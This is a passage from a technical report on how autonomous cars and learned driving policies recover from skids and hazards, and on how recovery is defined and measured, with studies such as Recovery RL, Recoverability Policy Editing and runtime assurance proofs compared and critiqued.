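That makes 7 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 294 start states. Ilie and colleagues widened the ranges of sideslip and yaw rate until no controller could recover from the corners of the grid. The simulator, Gym-Khana, is deterministic, so one attempt from each state is enough. According to Gym-Khana's *Configuration* page, a user can set the car's position, steering, speed, heading, yaw rate and slip angle exactly. Unless the user also supplies wheel speeds, the simulator starts the wheels rolling without slip, which is easier to recover from than a skid with locked or spinning wheels.

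The grid goes far beyond the states the learned policies were trained to recover from. Training covered sideslip up to 20° and yaw rates up to 45°/s, but the smallest non-zero values in the grid are about 27° and 248°/s. Only the six states with no sideslip and no rotation fall inside the training ranges. In two of those six, the car also has no heading error, so it is already driving straight down the middle of the lane and needs no recovery.

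Five controllers attempted the grid. The Stanley path tracker, a classical method, computes its steering from the heading error and the distance to the path. It holds the initial speed and never brakes. The model predictive controller repeatedly plans ahead with a simplified model of the car and its tyres, because the full tyre model would take too long to compute. The other three are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward:

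- **The racing-only policy** earned reward for progress around a track and a penalty for leaving it. It discovered drifting as the fastest way through corners, and had no recovery training.
- **The recovery-only policy** trained from scratch on disturbed starts. It earned 100 points for reaching the recovered region, lost 50 for leaving the lane and lost one point for every second that passed.
- **The transferred policy** began as the racing-only policy and then continued training with the recovery rewards.

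If a controller recovers from n of the N = 294 start states, and the i-th successful attempt takes time Tᵢ, the three measures are

recovery rate = n/N

recovery time = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)/n

recovery improvement = (n − n₀)/n₀ × 100%

where n₀ = 38 is the number of states from which the Stanley tracker recovers.

| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Recovery rate | Improvement over Stanley | Mean recovery time |
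|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 | 12.9% | – | 0.79 s |
| Model predictive controller | 43 | 14.6% | 13.2% | 0.81 s |
| Recovery-only policy | 94 | 32.0% | 147.4% | 0.45 s |
| Racing-only policy | 95 | 32.3% | 150.0% | 1.23 s |
| Transferred policy | 109 | 37.1% | 186.8% | 0.74 s |

The 186.8% improvement is relative to a low baseline, and the recovery rate rose by 24 percentage points. The mean times cover only successful attempts, so a controller that recovers from a few difficult states may look slower as a result. On the 38 states that the Stanley tracker could handle, the transferred policy recovered from 37 and took 0.35 s on average, compared with 0.79 s for the tracker.

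Surprisingly, the racing-only policy did as well as the policy trained only on recovery, though it had never practiced recovery. Racing might help only by exposing a policy to a wider range of states. To test this, Ilie and colleagues trained two more recovery-only policies on larger initial skids, introduced from the start for one and gradually for the other. They recovered from 87 and 92 states, no better than the original 94. The totals differ so little that another training run might reorder them, but no policy without racing experience came close to 109.

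The comparison with classical control is weaker. The Stanley tracker cannot slow down, which is a severe handicap in a skid, and the predictive controller's model leaves out much of how sliding tyres behave. Ilie and colleagues say they do not claim to beat the best predictive controllers designed for drifting.

The transferred policy failed from 185 of the 294 start states, and nobody has established how many of those were physically unrecoverable. The policy recovered from the other 109, and the Stanley tracker recovered from one more, so at least 110 are recoverable. The researchers also chose the edges of the grid, and a wider grid would have lowered every controller's recovery rate. They therefore use the rate only to compare controllers and attach no meaning to its absolute value.

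### 179 runs on a physical car

For the physical tests, Ilie and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale racing car on a smooth epoxy floor, with 3D-printed covers on its tyres to reduce grip. They fitted 29 parameters of the simulator to recordings of the real car, including its steering lag and tyre behaviour, and retrained the policy from scratch in the adjusted simulator. During training, they randomly varied the least certain parameters by about 5% so that the policy would not depend on their exact values.

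To produce a skid, the researchers replayed a fixed series of commands and then gave the controller full authority. The car enters the skid through its own motion, but its starting state is less precisely controlled than with a simulator reset. In the hard case, for example, the middle half of the runs began with yaw rates from 70°/s to 176°/s. Each controller had 30 attempts at each of three start states. One recording was corrupted, which left 179 runs.

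| Start state | Median sideslip | Median yaw rate | Median heading error | Stanley tracker | Transferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −6° | 45°/s | −16° | 21 of 30 (70%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Medium | −19° | 92°/s | 0° | 4 of 30 (13%) | 28 of 29 (97%) |
| Hard | 28° | −120°/s | −36° | 0 of 30 (0%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The transferred policy's advantage is too large to be due to chance, particularly in the medium case. The exact rates are less certain, because with 30 runs a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The researchers also selected the three states to give a mixture of successes and failures, rather than sampling them from real skids.

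The runs also leave most of the simulated grid unchecked. Even the hard case has a median yaw rate of only about half the smallest non-zero value in the grid, although its heading error is well outside the grid's range. The physical results show that the policy works on a real car in moderate skids, but it has been tested on a car spinning at 500°/s only in simulation.

In both settings the car followed a straight path with no other traffic, and the policy received accurate data on the car's motion. For the physical car, an external motion-capture system measured position and movement 200 times a second. A road car would have to estimate its sideslip from its own sensors during a skid. Ilie and colleagues deliberately leave out perception and planning, and they name curved roads and onboard sensing as future work.

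The car was also one-tenth scale, so its 2.2 m lane was equivalent to a 22 m road for a full-size car, which gave the policy far more room to slide than an ordinary lane would. If the grip is the same, speeds scale with the square root of length, so 4–5 m/s corresponds to roughly 13–16 m/s (45–57 km/h) at full size.

The transferred policy is also specialized for skids. Ilie and colleagues intend it for a driver-assistance system in which another controller does the everyday driving and takes over again after the skid. Their experiments don't test that handover. Each simulated attempt ends when the car enters the recovered region, and the physical car brakes to a halt once it gets there.

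## Whether the policy recovers with help

A car on the road rarely relies on its driving policy alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its main driving model generates, and Waymo (2026) calls this design non-negotiable for operating driverless cars at scale. Passengers are equally safe whether the policy or the backup software saves them, so a test with the backup switched off does not measure the safety of the car as sold.

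On the third view, the policy and its helpers should be judged together. But most helpers can't take over the driving permanently. An emergency braking system, for example, can stop a car but can't drive the rest of the trip. At some point the policy has to drive again, and the rescue has worked only if the policy is safe from then on.

In the fallen-load example, whether the car stops in time depends on when the fallback controller hands back control. The fallback starts braking after 0.2 s and would stop the car 1 m short of the load. Suppose it hands back control before the car has stopped, at speed v, and the slow policy's one-second delay starts again. The car then has 1 + v²/16 metres of road left, and the policy needs v + v²/16 metres to stop, so the handover is safe only at 1 m/s or less. At 10 m/s, 7.25 m of road remain, and the car hits the load before the policy starts braking.

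### When to hand control back

Designers have used several rules for ending an intervention. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a recovery policy drives the robot to a safe equilibrium, where a second controller can hold it. For a car, this equilibrium would usually be a standstill. The fallback in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) keeps control for a minimum number of steps and then returns it. That rule is untested because neither condition for a takeover occurred in the benchmark.

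*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) bases the switch to a recovery policy on estimated risk. Each robot learns by trial and error and has a task policy, which pursues the goal, and a recovery policy, which only reduces danger. A neural network called the safety critic estimates Q_risk(s, a), the discounted probability of a later violation if the robot takes action a in state s. The robot carries out the task policy's proposed action if that action's Q_risk is at most ε. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.

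The name "recovery set" in Recovery RL is misleading. The set contains the state-action pairs with a risk above ε, where the recovery policy takes over. It includes states the robot cannot recover from as well as ones it can.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and on a surgical robot arm that had to steer around obstacles. They report that its ratio of successes to violations during learning was 2 to 20 times as high as the next-best method's in simulation and three times as high on the arm. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. The method has no formal guarantee. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) also point out in *MESA* that learned risk estimates do not transfer easily to new environments.

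The critic also estimates the risk for the two policies working together. A low value means that the robot is safe when the recovery policy can take over, but the task policy might still fail on its own. A car built this way could count as safe even if the recovery policy had to intervene at every bend.

### Recoverability Policy Editing

Guan and Li set a stricter condition. In their method, Recoverability Policy Editing, help ends when the vehicle is back in the original policy's feasible set, where that policy stays safe indefinitely by itself. The recoverable set contains the states from which this is possible:

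R_π = {s outside F_π : some corrected policy leads from s to F_π in finite time without entering an unsafe state}

The method first finds the feasible set F_π by the backward elimination described earlier. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the vehicle takes action a in state s, and let F be 1 for the states not yet removed and 0 for the others. Each round applies what is known as a Bellman operator, a rule that updates a state's value from the value of the state that follows:

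(T_π F)(s) = 0 if s is unsafe, and F(f(s, π(s))) otherwise

The policy's own action appears in this formula because the aim is to find out where the policy is safe without help.

Next comes a score for the states outside it. If a corrected policy brings the vehicle from s into the feasible set after n steps, with no violation on the way, the score is

G(s) = βⁿ

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the vehicle becomes unsafe first, or never gets back, the score is 0. To find the best score that any correction could achieve, Guan and Li use a second Bellman operator:

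(T_rec G)(s) = 1 if s is in F_π, 0 if s is unsafe, and β · max_a G(f(s, a)) otherwise

This one takes the maximum over all actions, because the helper may choose any of them. Take β = 0.9 and a vehicle in state A, which can reach the feasible set by way of B and then C. With every score outside the feasible set starting at 0, the values spread outwards one step per round:

| Round | C (one step away) | B (two steps) | A (three steps) |
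|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The three-step return scores 0.9³ = 0.729. If A also had a five-step way back, that route would score 0.59, so the maximum would still be 0.729. Choosing the action with the highest score at each step therefore gives the fastest safe return. The starting values don't affect the final scores, because each round multiplies the largest difference between two sets of guesses by at most β. With β = 0.9, less than a tenth of that difference remains after 22 rounds. Guan and Li use this shrinkage to prove that the process converges on a single answer.

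The last part is the correction itself. The edited policy is

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s)

where δ is a learned adjustment to the original policy's output and g is a gate with the value 0 or 1. The gate opens when the vehicle is outside the feasible set but inside the recoverable set, and closes when the vehicle gets back. While it is closed, the output is exactly that of the original policy, whose parameters never change.

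### Safe but out of reach

A vehicle can be physically savable even when no correction can bring it to a state where the policy is reliable. This happens in Guan and Li's motorway simulation. The policy is reliable within its feasible set, which in this simulation is a region around the lane centre of the main road. Parts of the slip road belong to the viability kernel, so some control could keep the car safe there, but no correction can move it from those parts into the feasible set.

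The score in these states is 0, so a closed gate stays closed and the policy drives on towards a crash that another controller could have prevented. Guan and Li leave such states out of training because a correction could never earn a reward there. This is a sensible way to focus the training, but a real car would need a further fallback, such as a controller that holds it on the slip road or brings it to a stop.

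The recoverable set also depends on the policy being helped. A better policy usually has a larger feasible set, so the helper has more states to which it can return the car. Two cars with the same brakes, in the same position, could therefore differ in whether they count as recoverable, and a high score partly reflects the quality of the policy that takes over after the help ends.

### What the guarantee assumes

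Guan and Li prove that the edited policy keeps the vehicle safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. Much of this follows from the definitions, since a recoverable state is one from which a safe return exists. They also prove a harder result, that their procedure finds every such state and the fastest way back from each. Both results assume that the gate has the exact sets and that each action has one fixed outcome.

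The working system has two neural networks instead. One is the feasibility network described earlier, which estimates F. If one of its finite training runs ends without a failure, every state in it gets the label 1, and if a failure occurs, every state up to that point gets 0. The other estimates G, with a discount of 0.99 per step. The gate follows these rules:

- It opens when F < 0.3 and G ≥ 0.1.
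- It closes when F > 0.9.

The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents the gate from switching back and forth when an estimate hovers around a single threshold. The cutoff for G is generous, because with a discount of 0.99 a guaranteed return that takes about 230 steps still scores 0.1. A learned score also mixes speed with probability. An immediate return with a 50% chance of success and a guaranteed return after 69 steps both score about 0.5, although the second is clearly preferable.

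Training the correction also depends on the first network. An attempt earns its reward when F rises above 0.9, so reaching a state where F is wrongly high earns as much as a real recovery.

The red-light case, in which the original policy crashed at 14.1 s, shows what an error of this kind looks like. With the correction available, the gate opened three times, for 2.1 s in total:

| Correction | Time | Result when Guan and Li removed it |
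|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0–9.9 s | collision |
| Second | 11.4–12.3 s | collision |
| Third | 12.9–13.2 s | no collision, but clearance fell from 0.531 m to 0.447 m |

Each correction moved the planned path to the left and raised the planned speed. The car went from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed in front of the side car. (It sped up on the approach to a red light. Only collisions and departures from the drivable area count as unsafe, so the safety score would not have penalised running the light.)

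The gate closed at 9.9 s because F had risen above 0.9. But the car crashed when Guan and Li removed only the second correction, so the original policy alone would almost certainly have crashed from 9.9 s onward, and the car had not returned to the feasible set. No network could have predicted at 9.9 s that the side car would set off at 11.3 s, although the exact feasible set would have accounted for that recorded movement. The third correction was the opposite error, because the car would have got through without it.

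### The test on 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li then ran the original and edited policies in 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban drives. Many of these scenarios were rare and hazardous, so the failure rates are far higher than in everyday driving. The original policy had a collision or left the drivable area in 244 scenarios and stayed safe in the other 1,464. For comparison, Guan and Li retrained all of the original policy's parameters with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same unsafe training scenarios they used for the correction.

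| | Original policy | Edited policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | – | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe scenarios kept safe, of 1,464 | – | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Still unsafe | 244 | 127 | 133 |
| Newly unsafe | – | 13 | 593 |
| Total unsafe | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The edited policy still failed in 127 of the 244 scenarios where the original had failed, and it also failed in 13 that the original had handled. Total failures therefore fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of about 43%. The paper's abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that is the repair rate, which leaves out the 13 new failures.

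The two methods repaired almost the same number of scenarios, and the difference of six could easily be due to chance. The gate's main benefit is that it protects the driving that already worked. With the gate, average scores on the originally safe scenarios for comfort, efficiency, compliance and the other nuPlan measures changed by no more than half a point out of 100. The retrained policy failed in nearly three times as many scenarios as the original. But it was a weak baseline, because it trained only on scenarios where the original policy had failed. Guan and Li mention ways to limit this kind of forgetting, such as penalising departures from the original model, and comparing the gate with one of those would be more informative.

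The gate opened in 202 of the 244 originally unsafe scenarios (82.79%) and was open 39.36% of the time. In the other 42 scenarios, it stayed closed because either F never fell far enough or G was too low, so the edited policy drove exactly as the original did and failed in the same way. In the remaining 85 failures, the gate opened but the vehicle still became unsafe, perhaps because the help came too late or the correction was poor. Recovery may also have been physically impossible in some of these scenarios.

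In the originally safe group, the gate opened in 85 of 1,464 scenarios (5.81%) and was open for 1.19% of the time. All 13 new failures must be among those 85, because a closed gate changes nothing. So opening the gate in a scenario the policy would have survived led to failure in about 15% of cases.

The edit may do more harm than good in a car that mostly meets easy traffic. It repaired 48% of the unsafe scenarios and spoiled 0.89% of the safe ones. If those rates carried over unchanged, it would cause more failures than it prevented wherever fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios were unsafe without it. The harm would probably be smaller in practice, because the safe scenarios in the test were unusually difficult and the gate should open less often on a quiet road. Still, one in seven test scenarios was unsafe, which makes any intervention look better than it would in ordinary use.

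### Avoiding a collision by getting stuck

A helper can also prevent collisions without restoring safe driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) surrounds an unchanged driving policy with software that checks each proposed trajectory for collisions, road departures and lack of progress. When no proposal passes, a recovery planner takes over. Its library of manoeuvres includes braking, creeping forward, driving round an obstacle and reversing. A general-purpose AI model, Anthropic's Opus 5, picks a manoeuvre and its settings. The checking software then accepts the result or returns the reasons for rejecting it, so that the model can try again. The original policy gets control back as soon as one of its own proposals passes.

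The researchers added the parts one at a time to the SparseDriveV2 policy and tested each version on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of ordinary and unusual routes in the CARLA simulator. Before they added the recovery planner, a cautious fallback took over whenever every proposal failed.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With trajectory checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
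| With better detection of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checks alone removed nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes were completed successfully. A car that refuses every dangerous plan may sit behind an obstacle until time runs out. The version with only the checks would therefore look much better on a collision count, but not on a recovery test that requires a return to normal driving. Recovery planning got more cars moving again, but collisions almost tripled from their lowest level, because driving round an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

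The choice of manoeuvre mattered more than having a library of them. The full system recovered in 67.4% of its attempts, while a version that picked manoeuvres at random recovered in 52.7%. The random version's overall success rate was 73.0%, one percentage point lower than with the cautious fallback.

Even so, the full system triggered recovery 20.3 times per kilometre, about once every 50 m. By Guan and Li's definition, most of those handovers probably did not return the car to its policy's feasible set, though new hazards will have caused some of the triggers. The model also takes on the order of seconds to decide. That delay is acceptable for a car stuck behind roadworks, but the fallback has only a quarter of a second to react to a load that lands 30 m ahead.

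### Certifying the recovery mode

Recovery RL, Guan and Li's working system and *AutoAgent0* cannot prove in advance that a rescue will work. The first two depend on learned estimates, and the third checks each trajectory only over a limited horizon. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) seek such a proof by certifying recoverability instead of invariance. A set of states is invariant under a controller if the controller never takes the vehicle out of it, as is true of a policy's feasible set. Proving invariance for a learned or aggressive policy requires a model of the vehicle that holds wherever the policy takes it, including the limit of tyre grip, where models are least reliable.

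Berrueta and colleagues certify a trusted recovery mode, such as a controller that follows a conservative line, and ensure that the vehicle can always switch to it. They prove nothing about the driving policy itself, which may be any kind of neural network or a newly finished experiment.

The certificate takes the form of a recovery tube around a reference path x_r(t), which is a path that the recovery mode would itself follow. The tube contains every state within a distance r of the path:

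T_r = {(x, t) : d(x, x_r(t)) ≤ r}

Here d is a weighted distance that can include speeds and angles as well as position. Before deployment, the designer has to show that every state in the tube is safe, that the recovery mode's commands there are within the vehicle's physical limits, and that the recovery mode pulls neighbouring paths together at some rate γ. If the vehicle then switches at time τ from anywhere inside the tube, its distance from the reference shrinks exponentially:

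d(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) · d(τ)

With γ = 0.14 per second, for example, the distance halves about every five seconds. Wind and modelling errors can push the vehicle outwards, but the recovery mode pulls it inwards at a rate of γr at the edge of the tube. The guarantee therefore holds as long as disturbances push outwards no faster than that, though the vehicle may end up near the reference instead of on it.

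The switching rule works as follows:

1. Predict where the current policy will take the vehicle over the next few seconds.
2. Find the first moment at which the predicted path leaves the tube.
3. Choose a switching time before that moment. The choice weighs how far the vehicle will be from the reference, how much the recovery mode would improve matters compared with carrying on, and how abruptly the commands would change.
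4. Repeat with new measurements.

Any switching time before the predicted exit is safe, so a bad choice in the third step makes the handover rougher but does not affect the guarantee. The system keeps comparing the measured state with the tube, so it can also switch early if the prediction is wrong.

Berrueta and colleagues first tried this on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle whose exact size was not given to the controllers. In all 20 trials the aircraft switched in time and reached its goal, taking 5.2 s on average. A rival method uses the same recovery mode but continuously blends its commands with the policy's. It was also safe in all 20 trials but took 6.7 s. A simpler safety filter crashed every time, but this is weak evidence against the filter because it was set to avoid a ball of radius 0.30 m, and the obstacle's surface was at least 0.66 m from its centre. The proof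 for these tubes covers the first 14 seconds of flight, and some gusts were stronger than it allows for, though no aircraft left its tube.

### Eight recoveries in the rain

The second test used a full-size autonomous racing car on a wet track, at up to 20 m/s. The policy followed an aggressive racing line and the recovery mode followed a conservative one. To make the calculations fast enough, Berrueta and colleagues reduced the tube to two quantities, the car's sideways distance e from the conservative line in metres and the rate ė at which that distance changes:

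0.5e² + 1.5ė² ≤ 1

A car that is not moving sideways can be up to 1.41 m from the line. At 1 m, it can drift outwards at no more than 0.58 m/s. About ten times a second, two planners on the car predicted its path under each mode for the next five seconds. The software allowed half a second for the handover.

Over 30 minutes the system carried out eight recoveries. In one of them, it forecast a violation 1.68 s ahead and scheduled the switch for 0.75 s later, leaving 0.93 s to spare. The car's sideways error and drift peaked at less than 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s and then died away. Across all eight recoveries, the median sum of error and drift fell from 0.38 just before the switch to 0.04 after the recovery.

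Every recovery began inside the tube, as the method intends. The highest sum before any switch was 0.80, and even if all of that had been drift, the left side of the tube condition would have been 0.96. The runs don't show whether the edge of the tube is in the right place on a wet track. They also don't show that the aggressive mode would have crashed without the switch, because letting it continue would have been irresponsible. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

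The two-variable tube also leaves out sideslip and yaw rate, which Ilie and colleagues needed to describe a skid. A car that has begun to spin can still pass the tube check if it is close to its line and hardly drifting from it. The certificate assumes that the recovery controller can handle everything the two variables omit. That is a strong assumption in heavy rain, and Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the certificate for the recovery mode.

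Their proof also covers only a single handover, after which the recovery mode keeps control, and they leave the conditions for a certified return to the policy for future work. The racing car did go back to its aggressive line between recoveries, but those returns were not certified. Guan and Li, by contrast, define precisely where the policy can safely take over again, but have only a learned estimate of whether the car is there. The return is harder to judge when the policy is still learning, because its feasible set changes as it improves. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a study of robots that learn in the real world, therefore treats the return of control as a decision that has to adapt along with the policy.

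## What counts as recovered

Guan and Li count a vehicle as recovered only when it is back in the feasible set, where its own policy stays safe without help. Most tests use weaker criteria, which also differ from test to test because researchers usually wrote each test for one kind of trouble.

Ilie and colleagues reviewed earlier work on skidding cars and found that each study defined recovery differently, so no two results could be compared. Yin and colleagues (2020), who simulated a car spinning after a high-speed rear-end collision, counted an episode as safely completed when the car came to a stop. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a policy to avoid obstacles after the rear tyres lose their grip. Ilie and colleagues report that this work defines recovery as keeping sideslip under 1° for 100 time steps. Fatima, Ellefsen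 and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, count a stuck car as recovered once it exceeds 5 km/h. Kieto's proposed test requires the car to hold its lane for one second.

The time allowed varies just as much. Fatima and colleagues allow 30 steps, Kieto allows 5 s, and Ilie and colleagues let a simulated attempt run for about 20 s or 46 m of travel, whichever comes first. A step limit can be converted to time only if the step length is known. A hundred steps last 1 s at 0.01 s per step, but 5 s at 0.05 s per step.

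Ilie and colleagues base their recovered region on physics, which is better than choosing an arbitrary duration, but physics determines only the region's centre. They acknowledge that the seven limits around that centre are design choices.

### One run, four verdicts

Suppose a car driven throughout by its policy, with no help, hits a patch of ice at 36 km/h and begins to slide with 15° of sideslip. The policy ends the skid after 1.2 s, but by then the car is 2.5 m off its line, in an empty oncoming lane. It drives straight there for a little over a second and then steers back. From 3.9 s it stays within 0.5 m of its lane centre and 5° of the lane's direction until, at 9 s, it takes the next bend too fast and leaves the road.

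| Criterion | Verdict | When | What the car is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 5 km/h | recovered | 0 s | sliding at 36 km/h |
| Sideslip under 1° for 100 steps of 0.01 s | recovered | 2.2 s | driving in the oncoming lane |
| Within 0.5 m and 5° of the lane for 1 s | recovered | 4.9 s | driving normally |
| Back in the policy's feasible set | not recovered | – | leaves the road at 9 s |

Whether a run counts as recovered also depends on what the car may do while recovering. Kieto's test forbids only collisions, so it does not penalize the car for entering the oncoming lane. This run exceeds Ilie and colleagues' limit of half a lane width before the skid ends, so it fails their test.

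The feasible-set criterion is the strictest of the four, but it can count an unrelated failure as a failure to recover. The failure at the bend may have had nothing to do with the ice. A policy that always takes that bend too fast would fail from every start state on that road, however well it handled skids. A tester can check this by running the same policy along the same stretch without the ice. The criterion also requires a long enough run, since a test that ended at 8 s would have shown nothing wrong.

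### When moving again counts as success

Fatima and colleagues worked in the CARLA simulator with a policy that, without help, was stalled for 27% of the time on a straight road, 36% at a roundabout and 67% at a T-junction. They added a rule-based recovery module, which takes over after a collision, when the car leaves the road, or when its speed has stayed below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps. The module tries simple manoeuvres such as reversing with the wheels turned. The software logs a success if the car exceeds 5 km/h within 30 steps and a failure if it doesn't. In both cases, the policy then resumes driving.

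Taken literally, this rule means a car that runs off the road at 15 km/h counts as recovered at the first check, while it is still on the grass.

They also retrained the policy with the module active. A statistical model fitted to driving logs estimated the risk of each recovery action, and the policy earned extra reward for low-risk ones. The experiment compared four conditions, with 20 episodes per scenario in each. The percentages are the shares of recovery attempts that succeeded:

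| Condition | Policy | Recovery module | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | original | none | – | – | – |
| B | original | tries manoeuvres in a fixed order | 30.3% | 1.7% | 31.4% |
| C | retrained | tries manoeuvres in a fixed order | 62.9% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| D | retrained | picks the lowest estimated risk | 46.9% | 5.7% | 26.3% |

The T-junction results are a good reason to distrust the criterion. Condition B had the highest success rate there, yet its car covered only 9.5 m per episode and was stalled 59% of the time. In condition C the success rate was about half as high, but the car covered 23.7 m and was stalled 33% of the time. According to Fatima and colleagues, the original policy tends to repeat whatever got it stuck, so the module has to free it again. Each release that reaches 5 km/h counts as another success.

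Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion ignores where the car ends up, and suggest that it may therefore underestimate how well recovery works. In the T-junction results, however, the criterion appears to overestimate it.

### Whether the progress was worth the collisions

Between conditions A and C, collisions rose by 365% on the straight road, 607% at the roundabout and 155% at the T-junction. This comparison changes the policy as well as adding the module. The separate effects can be worked out from the published percentages and rewards, which imply these collision counts per episode:

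| Condition | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.70 | about 5.3 | 0.95 |
| C | 3.95 | 5.30 | 2.55 |
| D | 4.70 | about 5.6 | 1.25 |

Adding the module to the original policy accounts for nearly all of the rise in collisions on the straight road and at the roundabout, but none of it at the T-junction. Collisions rose at the T-junction only with the retrained policy, and the difference between conditions B and C is small enough to be due to chance. At the roundabout, the car in condition C travelled 48 m per episode and hit something about every 9 m.

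The baseline may look better than it was. Fatima and colleagues mention that collisions can also end an episode. If collisions ended episodes in condition A, no episode there could have had more than one collision, and averages between 0.75 and 1.00 would be consistent with that limit.

Fatima and colleagues call the collision counts too high for safe deployment, but they argue that progress outweighed the extra collisions in some comparisons. Their measure, net reward, is the change in total reward between two conditions minus 20 points for each extra collision. From A to C, net reward is −104 on the straight road, −49 at the roundabout and +13 at the T-junction. From B to D, it is +58, +69 and +92 in the same order, and they conclude that the trade-off is worthwhile.

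But B and D both include the module, so comparing them cannot show whether it was worth adding. The same formula applied to A and D gives about −135, −84 and +75. The full system therefore comes out ahead only at the T-junction. (The reward used in training already deducts 20 points per collision. If the totals in this comparison did too, the formula charges for each collision twice, and without the second charge the roundabout figure becomes +13.)

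The answer also depends on the penalty for a collision. The T-junction gain from A to C was 44 points for 1.55 extra collisions, so it disappears if the penalty is more than 28 points per collision. During training, the car earned a bonus point for every step of a recovery in which it moved faster than 3 km/h. Twenty such steps were enough to offset the penalty for one collision, which seems far too small for a real car.

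### A safer level within t steps

A recovery criterion can also require the danger to fall by a deadline. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) considers a vehicle with an unverified main controller and a trusted safe controller. Software assesses the risk every 0.1 s and switches between the two controllers.

There are four risk levels, rather confusingly named "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the level depends on how much road would be left after an emergency stop, expressed in seconds of travel at the current speed. With a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 6.25 m to stop, which gives these distances:

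| Level | Spare road after an emergency stop | Distance to the crossing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | at least 3 s | at least 36.25 m |
| Safe | 2 to 3 s | 26.25 to 36.25 m |
| Unsafe | 1 to 2 s | 16.25 to 26.25 m |
| Bad | less than 1 s | less than 16.25 m |

The main controller drives at the "safer" level, and the safe controller takes over when the risk rises to "safe". The system is recoverable within t steps if every possible run meets two conditions:

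- The vehicle never reaches "bad", even between two checks.
- Whenever the vehicle is at "safe", it is at "safer" t steps later.

The vehicle may pass through "unsafe" states before it recovers. A program tries to prove the property by searching for a counterexample. It represents speeds and positions by symbols instead of particular numbers, so one search covers every case the scenario allows. If the search finds no counterexample, the property holds in all of those cases. A recovery rate measured from sampled start states cannot give that assurance, but the proof is only as reliable as its model of the car and the pedestrian.

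In the pedestrian scenario, Nigam and Talcott proved that the car always gets back to "safer" within five steps. When the limit was four steps, the program found a counterexample.

A calculation shows why the fifth step can matter. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 26.25 m from the crossing, is at the dangerous end of "safe". While it brakes as hard as possible, its stopping point stays fixed at 20 m before the crossing. To reach "safer", those 20 m must equal three seconds of travel at its current speed, so it has to slow to 6.67 m/s. That takes 0.42 s, which is slightly longer than four steps (0.40 s) but within five (0.50 s).

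The car in this calculation misses the four-step deadline by about 0.02 s and is never close to hitting anyone. When Nigam and Talcott raised the margin for "safer" from three seconds to five, the five-step proof also failed, with the same car and brakes. Designers have to balance the deadline, because a long one leaves the vehicle at higher risk for longer, while a short one may require more braking than the vehicle is capable of.

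Sensor faults can also break the guarantee. Nigam and Talcott let the measured position of the pedestrian be wrong by up to a fixed share of the distance to the car. The five-step result held for errors of 10% and 12.5% but failed at 33% and 50%. When the pedestrian is 26 m away, an error of 12.5% is a little over 3 m. They didn't test values between 12.5% and 33%, so the limit lies somewhere in that range.

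Returning to a "safer" state is a weaker result than returning to the feasible set. The main controller, which nobody has verified, resumes driving and may immediately raise the risk again. The definition requires only that the safe controller lower the risk each time. Nigam and Talcott suggest setting the target risk level well below the level that triggers the takeover, so that the vehicle does not keep switching between controllers.

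They also had to change the definition of "safer" to get their proof. With the margins alone, the program found a counterexample in which the car was moving very slowly about half a metre from the crossing. They therefore counted any car below a chosen low speed as "safer" wherever it is, so stopping is always a recovery.

### Whether a stopped car has recovered

Current practice is largely consistent with that rule. When an automated vehicle can't continue safely, it is supposed to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over, stopping and switching on its hazard lights. A stationary car will not run into anyone, and after a collision like the one Yin and colleagues simulated, the car may be damaged, so driving on could be the worse choice.

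Other road users still have to get past it. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of stopped automated vehicles causing trouble:

- In Austin in 2026, a vehicle stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders moved it by hand.
- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of one neighbourhood and could not clear the road.
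- During severe weather in Austin, several vehicles pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

All of these vehicles caused harm without hitting anything, so they would pass a collision-based test. The ambulance case is the most serious because a delay of minutes can be fatal.

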